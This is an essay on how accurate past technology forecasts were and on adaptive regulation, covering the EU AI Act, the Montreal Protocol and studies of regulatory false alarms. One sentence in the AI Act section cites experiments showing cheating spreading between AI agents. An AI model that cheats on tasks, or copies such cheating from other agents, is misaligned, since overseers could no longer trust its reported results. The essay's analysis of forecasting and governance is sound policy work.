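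A success rate below half is not necessarily poor. *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997) recounts an example from Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, that shows why. If three outcomes have probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 per cent, a sensible forecaster names the third and expects to be wrong 60 per cent of the time. Whether forecasters did badly therefore depends on how confident they were.

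In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one. About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

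Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and would have backed some of these at odds of up to five to one. That implies a confidence of at least 83 per cent in the main list, so 45 per cent is a poor result. However, nobody asked other informed people in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations, so we cannot tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries.

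About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when the technologies behind computing were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. Such trends help forecasters predict what machines will be able to do, but not what people will do with them. The 100 forecasts were mostly about technologies rather than their effects.

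Accuracy scores also depend on who does the scoring. The futurist Hines reports that he and his colleagues rated their own forecasts about 67 per cent accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent for his. Albright's independent panel gave much lower scores, although it judged different forecasts. Vague wording gives scorers a lot of freedom. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use by 1988 can be scored as true or false depending on what counts as reliable.

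### Who understood the telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Pool and his students studied predictions made about the telephone from 1876 until the Second World War to see which forecasting methods had worked. The best forecasters combined technical knowledge with market analysis, asking what the device could do, what the service would cost and who would pay for it.

Alexander Graham Bell foresaw the telephone network in an 1878 letter to investors, when most telephones linked only two places. Cities already had networks of gas and water pipes, and he proposed a similar network of wires that would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office.

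In 1876, William Orton, the president of the telegraph company Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, his company was carrying nearly 20 million messages a year, and its traffic had more than quadrupled in a decade. That growth was real, but it was no reason to expect that people would prefer talking to sending telegrams.

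Some people expected the telephone to be used for broadcasting. This was reasonable before radio. A company in Hungary began sending news, concerts and lectures by telephone in 1893 and eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. Radio later did the same job better. A forecast about one technology can therefore fail because of another that does not yet exist.

Pool also found that the telephone had opposite effects. It helped firms put thousands of office workers in skyscrapers, because they no longer needed messengers and lifts to carry messages. It also helped people and firms move to the suburbs. Which effect was stronger in a given city depended on land prices, transport and planning rules.

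Pool already knew the outcomes when he judged the methods, so his explanation needs testing on other technologies. He accepted that explaining the past is almost as hard as predicting the future. In *Forecasting the Internet*, Book and Frontani (2002) based a study of early predictions about the internet on his work.

### Checking predictions in medicine

Health services have to budget for new drugs and devices, so they have a practical reason to check their forecasts, and they can do so within a few years. Many use horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new technologies.

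In 2004 Sue Simpson and colleagues assessed the accuracy of Britain's early-warning system for health technologies with the measures used for medical tests. The system had predicted which technologies would have a large impact on the health service, and three to five years later experts judged which ones had. The system had flagged 71 per cent of the high-impact technologies (its sensitivity) and left 73 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity).

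Only 14 per cent of the flagged technologies went on to have a large impact, while 98 per cent of the unflagged ones did not. Together, these percentages fit roughly the following counts:

| | Large impact | No large impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 7 | 111 | 118 |

The system classified most low-impact technologies correctly, but high-impact technologies were so rare that most of its warnings were still false alarms. It was right in 73 per cent of the 118 cases. Predicting "no large impact" every time would have been right in 111 cases, or 94 per cent, but would have missed all seven high-impact technologies. Whether the system's five useful warnings justify its 30 false alarms depends on the cost of following up each one. Its sensitivity, the share of high-impact technologies it identified, is also very uncertain, with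 a 95 per cent confidence interval from 36 to 92 per cent.

*Hospital-Based Health Technology Assessment (HB-HTA)* (2016) followed up 34 technologies that one hospital had adopted between 2002 and 2011 after assessing them. Five were no longer in use. The researchers compared the expected number of patients for the other 29 with data from 2012:

| Patients treated | Technologies |
|---|---|
| As expected | 8 |
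| More than expected | 4 |
| Fewer than expected | 15 |
| No data | 2 |

The hospital probably tended to overestimate demand, since a split as uneven as 15 to 4 would occur only about 2 per cent of the time if errors in both directions were equally likely. Where data on length of stay were available, patients stayed 61 per cent longer than expected. Two technologies had more complications than expected, and three had lower success rates.

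In 16 of the 29 cases, doctors had also changed which patients they used the technology for. Seven of these changes narrowed the use and six broadened it. An assessment made before adoption could therefore have become out of date even if it was accurate about the original patients. The study does not cover the six technologies that the hospital assessed but did not accept, so it cannot show whether any of them would have been useful.

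This evidence is better than most evidence on older forecasts because the researchers started with every technology in a defined group, instead of picking memorable successes and failures. It is still hard to learn which scanning methods work best. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that the field has no standard guidance for reporting how scanners identify, select and rank new technologies.

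### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Simpson and colleagues recognised that an early-warning system may reduce the impact of the technologies it flags, since its main purpose is to help the health service control their spread. If a flagged technology had little impact, the warning may therefore have succeeded, just as a traffic jam forecast by an app may not form because drivers take other routes.

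Counting the harms that occurred can understate how accurate past warnings were, because some warnings lead governments to prevent the harm. Suppose assessors issue ten warnings, all of which would come true if ignored. If governments act on six and prevent the harm, the assessors will seem to have been right only four times out of ten, whereas they would have had a perfect record if governments had ignored every warning. The warnings about lead and asbestos are famous partly because governments took so long to act on them.

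Comparing places that acted with places that did not can help show whether caution was justified. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug was sold in West Germany and many other countries. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but in at most a few dozen in the United States. If every country had refused the drug, Kelsey might have seemed needlessly cautious.

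Comparing countries that acted on a warning with countries that did less can also provide evidence against the warning. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits. Some countries did much less and also had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries may have benefited from repairs that others had made to shared software, so the comparison is less clear than it is for thalidomide.

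The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) proposes judging a forecast by whether it led to a better decision than people would have made without it. This test is fairer to warnings that people heed, but it is harder to apply because someone has to estimate what people would otherwise have decided. Assessors can make this easier by stating forecasts conditionally, as the 1984 nuclear report did, and by naming something that can be measured before the final outcome. For instance, scientists could check whether CFCs were reaching the stratosphere without waiting to see how many people got skin cancer.

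### Whether systems methods did better

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) comes closest to a direct comparison of methods. The study collected forecasts for ten or more years ahead from 16 documents, most published between 1964 and 1990, and could check 435. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, usually within 30 per cent of the forecast period. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

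| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert judgement | 61 | 16% | 1 |

The table leaves out two groups with fewer than ten forecasts each. Trends did significantly better than expert judgement, but the gap between quantitative trends and models could easily be due to chance. When the predicted events happened, models had missed the date by an average of 5.0 years and quantitative trends by 5.4.

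These results provide little evidence about systems thinking. The models included several kinds of economic and population models, and only six of the 109 forecasts came from the two Club of Rome reports, *The Limits to Growth* and *Mankind at the Turning Point*. Four of those six succeeded, but six forecasts are too few to support a conclusion.

The effect of the forecasting method is also hard to separate from that of the source document. Success rates for quantitative trends ranged from 20 per cent in a United Nations report on agriculture to 68 per cent in a NASA report on space, a wider gap than that between the best and worst methods in the table. All but one of the forecasts in the RAND Corporation's 1964 study relied on expert judgement, and those forecasts make up nearly the whole expert group. The group's low score could therefore reflect the ambitious questions RAND asked.

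Mullins also concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, which the study calculates would succeed 21 per cent of the time. But Mullins only tested whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, so expert judgement passed despite scoring below 21 per cent. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019), whose organisation commissioned the study, is not convinced by its calculation of the guessing rate.

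Muehlhauser hoped to learn from past forecasts how far ahead people can forecast, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. Most forecasters did not say how confident they were, few had a reason to be accurate, and hardly any studies were designed to show which methods made forecasts more accurate. Many technology assessments also combine several methods, so a correct forecast cannot be credited to any one of them.

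A fair test of systems methods would give several teams the same new technologies to assess. Some teams, chosen at random, would map feedback loops or build simulations, while the rest would extend trends or consult experts. Every team would estimate the probability of each side effect on the same list before anyone knew the results. For most technologies, the results would take a decade or more. Health services could complete the test sooner, because they already list new technologies in advance and can check many of the results within five years.

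## Regulating technologies whose effects change after release

Regulators usually have to write rules before anyone can check the forecasts behind them. A technology's effects can also change after release, as more people use it or find new uses for it. Systems thinkers therefore want regulators to keep watching a technology and revise the rules as they learn, but they disagree about how well regulators can do this.

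Engineering X's *Governance of Complex Systems* (2024) describes a meeting of 27 researchers and practitioners from nine countries, who discussed six principles for organisations: teach systems thinking, use it in planning, strengthen accountability, monitor and adapt, include a wider range of people, and learn from failure. Teaching and inclusion received a lot of support, but participants disagreed about monitoring and adaptation. In one group, some thought regulation could adapt, while others considered it too blunt a tool for complex settings.

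### Three proposals for AI

The six principles do not tell a regulator when to act or on how much evidence. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, are more specific and make three proposals:

1. Regulators should have the power and resources to act early and on a large scale.
2. Rules should change in response to new information, while their overall goals stay the same.
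3. When a risk could spread through connected systems, regulators should act on less evidence than they would normally require.

They argue that the case for strong action can weaken with time, even as the evidence improves. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when people still know little about it. By the time scientists understand the disease, closing borders may achieve very little.

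The same can happen with software. Suppose a trading program may have a flaw that would permanently cost each firm that installs it £1 million. Ten of the 1,000 firms in a market have installed it, and the number doubles every month. The regulator can remove the program everywhere by closing the market for a week, which would cost £400 million now or later. Today the regulator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the flaw is real, so closing the market would save the other 990 firms an expected 0.5 × 990 = £495 million, which is more than the closure would cost. Six months later the chance has risen to 90 per cent, but only 360 firms have yet to install the program. The expected saving has fallen to 0.9 × 360 = £324 million, so closing the market is no longer worthwhile, even though the evidence of a flaw is stronger.

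This result depends on the fixed cost of closing the market. Suppose the regulator could instead ban further installations, and each firm left without the program lost £0.4 million in benefits. The ban would cost £396 million today but only £144 million in six months, so better evidence would strengthen the case for it. A lockdown is more like closing the market, because it disrupts everyone's life no matter how many people already have the disease.

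Regulators need to work at a large scale because thousands of firms may use the same program. Kolt and colleagues doubt that human inspectors could check them all, and think automated checks may become necessary. But they list AI models that evaluate other AI models as a possible source of new feedback loops. A regulator could reduce this danger by having people recheck a random sample of the automated results.

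Kolt and colleagues illustrate a lower evidence threshold with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. A regulator could tighten safety standards after worrying interim results, before the final ones arrive. They argue that the losses from waiting can be orders of magnitude larger than the burdens of acting early, because harm in connected systems multiplies, whereas those burdens often only add together.

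That is plausible for an extra safeguard, but the loss from delaying a whole technology is easy to underestimate. If a technology would bring benefits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in its first four years and 8 a year after that, a year's delay loses 8 in the long run, not just the first year's 1, because every later increase also arrives a year late.

### The EU AI Act in late 2026

Kolt and colleagues criticize the European Union's AI Act for tying systemic risk to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. They argue that this equates systemic risk with large-scale harm and overlooks how failures spread unpredictably between connected systems.

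The definition of systemic risk still stands in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of company size, but left this one unchanged. It also applied the same test in a new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A developer can break the ban without intending such output if the output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

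The complaint is only partly fair. The full definition of systemic risk also covers models that affect the EU market significantly because of their reach, and it refers to effects that can spread at scale along the value chain. A law also needs a test of foreseeability, since a company cannot guard against an effect that nobody could have expected. What a careful company can foresee depends on the methods available to it. Before Vaid's experiments, a developer could plausibly say it did not expect cheating to spread between AI agents, but that claim is now harder to defend.

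The Act's treatment of older systems is a bigger problem for technologies whose effects change after release. The requirements for high-risk systems apply to a system on the market before their start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Suppose a firm buys a hiring program in early 2027 and uses it only for advice, but three years later its recruiters follow every recommendation. This shift changes the program's effects without changing its design, so the requirements still would not apply.

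The amendment also postponed the start date for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, so systems released during those 16 months can qualify for this exemption too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but the Act sets no such deadline for those intended for private firms.

### Whether risk categories move harm elsewhere

The AI Act sorts AI systems into risk categories, such as prohibited and high-risk, and sets different requirements for each. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that fixed categories tend to move harm elsewhere instead of eliminating it. In Paz's main example, a regulator classifies automated hiring as high-risk and requires bias audits and human oversight. Companies respond by splitting the hiring program into a filter, a recommendation program and a human review. Each part falls below the regulatory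 threshold and passes its audit, but together they still discriminate. Small companies that cannot afford to comply leave the market, while the regulator sees excellent compliance figures.

This scenario is invented. Paz writes that the pattern recurs in practice but names no company or country where it has happened. A companion paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025), takes its evidence from engineering students who dropped out of university. Paz acknowledges there that AI rules are too new, and the data too fragmented, for a comparable analysis. Students adapt to course rules, but that does not show how AI companies respond to risk categories or whether people end up better off.

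The scenario would also be hard to carry out under the AI Act, which lists programs that filter job applications as high-risk in their own right. But the Act exempts programs that only prepare for an assessment, unless they profile people, so companies have some room to argue about whether a program is high-risk.

A New York City law provides better evidence that companies use such leeway. Since 2023 it has required employers to publish bias audits of hiring programs that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not use such programs, but employers have wide discretion to decide that the law does not cover theirs. The study did not measure discrimination, so it cannot show whether harm shifted elsewhere.

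Rules on chemicals have shifted harm from one substance to another. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but do trap heat. CFCs also trap heat, often more strongly, so restricting them slowed global warming as well as protecting the ozone layer, and prevented much more harm than the switch to HFCs caused.

Fixed categories also have advantages that would be hard to reproduce under Paz's alternative, in which regulators ask how each intervention changes the behaviour of the whole system. A small company can read a list and see that hiring programs are high-risk, but it cannot predict how a regulator will answer Paz's question. A court can enforce the list because it is easier to establish what a program does than how a market would have developed without it. The list also imposes the same duties on companies that sell the same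 product, while case-by-case judgements would favour those with the best lawyers. Continuous monitoring also costs money, so it could drive out small companies, as Paz fears categories do.

A regulator can combine the two approaches. The AI Act already uses its high-risk category to decide who must keep records and report serious incidents. Those reports could reveal discrimination across a whole hiring process if they covered its final decisions as well as each program's output.

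### How often early action means a needless ban

People often object that regulators who act on limited evidence will ban harmless things. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked this objection against past cases. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 alleged false alarms, in which regulators were said to have over-regulated a minor risk or regulated one that did not exist.

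They accepted only four: southern corn leaf blight (a maize disease), swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, and food irradiation as a risk to consumers' health. They sorted the mistaken cases into categories that included these:

| Category | Why it did not count as a false alarm | What such a case shows about early action |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence supported the danger | The warning was right, though the rule may still have cost too much |
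| "The jury is still out" | Scientists had not settled the question | Nothing yet |
| Risk not regulated | Someone gave a warning, but no rule followed | Nothing about the cost of rules |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics had left out some of the possible harms | It depends on which harms should count |
| Trade-off between risks | The rule reduced one risk and raised another | A rule can do harm even when the risk is real |

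Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of testing precaution against history but objected that Hansen and colleagues' criteria counted highly uncertain risks as real. Regulators often assume the worst to be on the safe side. For example, if they assume that children swallow a lot of contaminated soil, they will calculate a high exposure to dioxins, but this does not show that any child swallowed that much or fell ill. According to Cox, Hansen and colleagues treated such assumptions as evidence of real risk and some statistical associations as proof of cause. Such criteria would find few false alarms even if there had been many.

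Cox's objection undermines the figure of four but does not provide a better one. The critics' longer list is also weak, because it included risks that nobody had regulated and questions that science had not settled. The unsettled cases should count for neither side.

The 88 cases were ones that someone had called a false alarm, not a sample of all early rules, so four out of 88, or 4.5 per cent, is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against future precaution, but their data are not enough to support that conclusion.

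Counting false alarms also does little to measure the harm they cause. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Congress blocked a proposed ban on the sweetener saccharin and required a warning label instead, so shoppers could still buy it. Congress removed the label requirement in 2000, after research had shown that the cancer findings in rats did not apply to people. A mistaken precaution does less damage if people can keep using the product and lawmakers can easily reverse the rule.

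### The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

The Montreal Protocol on CFCs includes a procedure for revising its limits. Countries report each year how much of each substance they produce and trade, and scientists measure the gases and the ozone layer. At least every four years, expert panels assess the science, the available substitutes and the costs. Member countries must then reconsider the limits, but they do not have to change them.

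Members can tighten limits on a substance the treaty already covers by adopting an adjustment. They first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries that vote. The new limits bind every member about six months after the official notice, and national parliaments do not have to ratify them.

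Countries used this procedure quickly. The 1987 treaty required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the treaty's members changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new group of substances is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Countries did not add HFCs until 2016.

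The AI Act similarly requires the European Commission to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. The Commission can change the high-risk list itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. Adding a ban requires full legislation. Lawmakers added one in 2026 in response to the spread of apps that create fake nude images, and it took effect on 2 December, 28 months after the Act came into force.

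Kolt and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify what information would lead the Commission to change the high-risk list. They do not consider this a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every situation. But AI regulators have no single measurement comparable to the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere, so a vague trigger leaves a lot of room for disagreement about when to change the list.

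A narrower rule could have a more exact trigger. For example, employers might report selection rates every quarter. If one group's rate fell below 80 per cent of another's for two quarters in a row, the regulator would have six months to change the rules or publish its reasons for keeping them. Employers would know what could prompt a change, though not what the new rules would be. The regulator should also check who gets hired, because employers could improve their figures by interviewing people they had no intention of hiring.

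### What revision costs

Revising rules can disadvantage companies that comply early. A company that prepared for the AI Act's original deadline of August 2026 spent money that slower rivals could keep for another 16 months. The regulator can also create a reinforcing loop. If companies come to expect postponements, more of them will wait, and their lack of preparation will become an argument for the next postponement.

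Slow institutions contributed to this delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still under development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendment more cosmetic than real, since it mainly provided more time. On this view, the revision created uncertainty for companies without easing the rules much.

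Each revision also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule. A company with a lot at stake can send someone to every consultation, while the people a rule protects often cannot. Even the Montreal Protocol was affected. Developed countries were supposed to stop most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, but exemptions let some American strawberry growers continue for about another decade.

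A government that has the power to revise a rule can also use that power to abandon it. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order on AI safety. Kolt and colleagues include the president's power to modify or revoke such orders in their table of adaptation mechanisms, but a president can use that power without first looking at new evidence.

The right interval between reviews depends on the technology. A four-year interval suits gases that stay in the air for decades, but a program whose users double every month would have about 4,000 times as many after a year. More frequent reviews help only if the data are up to date, because strong corrections based on old data can themselves cause swings.

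### Whether systems thinking has improved regulation

In 2020 there was little evidence that systems thinking leads to better regulation. Van der Heijden (2020), in *Systems thinking and regulatory governance*, searched 15 leading journals on regulation and found 637 articles that used terms from systems thinking, of which only nine engaged with its ideas.

Seven of the nine articles drew on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law, the economy and science as separate systems, each with its own language and logic. They argued, for example, that companies may fail to comply with a rule because it makes no sense in business terms. Another article classified ways of regulating by algorithm. None of these eight showed that systems thinking had improved a regulator's results.

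The ninth paper used system dynamics to study a New York law on HIV testing. In the simulation, new diagnoses rose by different amounts at first, depending on how the state carried out the law, but the long-run patterns were similar. These results could help officials decide how many staff to hire in the first years, though the simulation did not test whether officials who used it made better decisions.

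The review covered only general journals on regulation, and van der Heijden notes that specialist journals publish more modelling studies. The review therefore shows how rarely scholars of regulation used systems thinking, but it does not rule out successes elsewhere. Van der Heijden also warns that a proper systems analysis takes a lot of time and money, so a regulator should expect some benefit from it.

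Newer work on AI is still mostly conceptual. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* (2025), for instance, argues for institutions that evolve with the technologies they regulate.

Public health offers a more direct test, though of community action rather than regulation. Steven Allender and colleagues (2021) reported a randomised trial in ten Australian communities. Residents in some of them mapped the local causes of childhood obesity and planned their own responses. Obesity and overweight fell relative to the comparison communities over the first two years, but the improvement did not last until the fourth year, which a two-year trial would have missed.

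Systems thinking can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Van der Heijden discusses a 2011 listeria outbreak that killed 33 Americans and was traced by investigators to melons from a single farm. In a book that applies Meadows's ideas to food safety, the legal scholar Timothy Lytton concluded that everyone seemed partly at fault and nobody entirely to blame. Van der Heijden warns that organisations can use such reasoning to excuse themselves. Yet the farm had washed its melons without disinfectant, and a private auditor had given it a high score shortly before the outbreak. A regulator can study why the whole food system failed to prevent the outbreak and still require farms to disinfect their wash water and auditors to check that they do.
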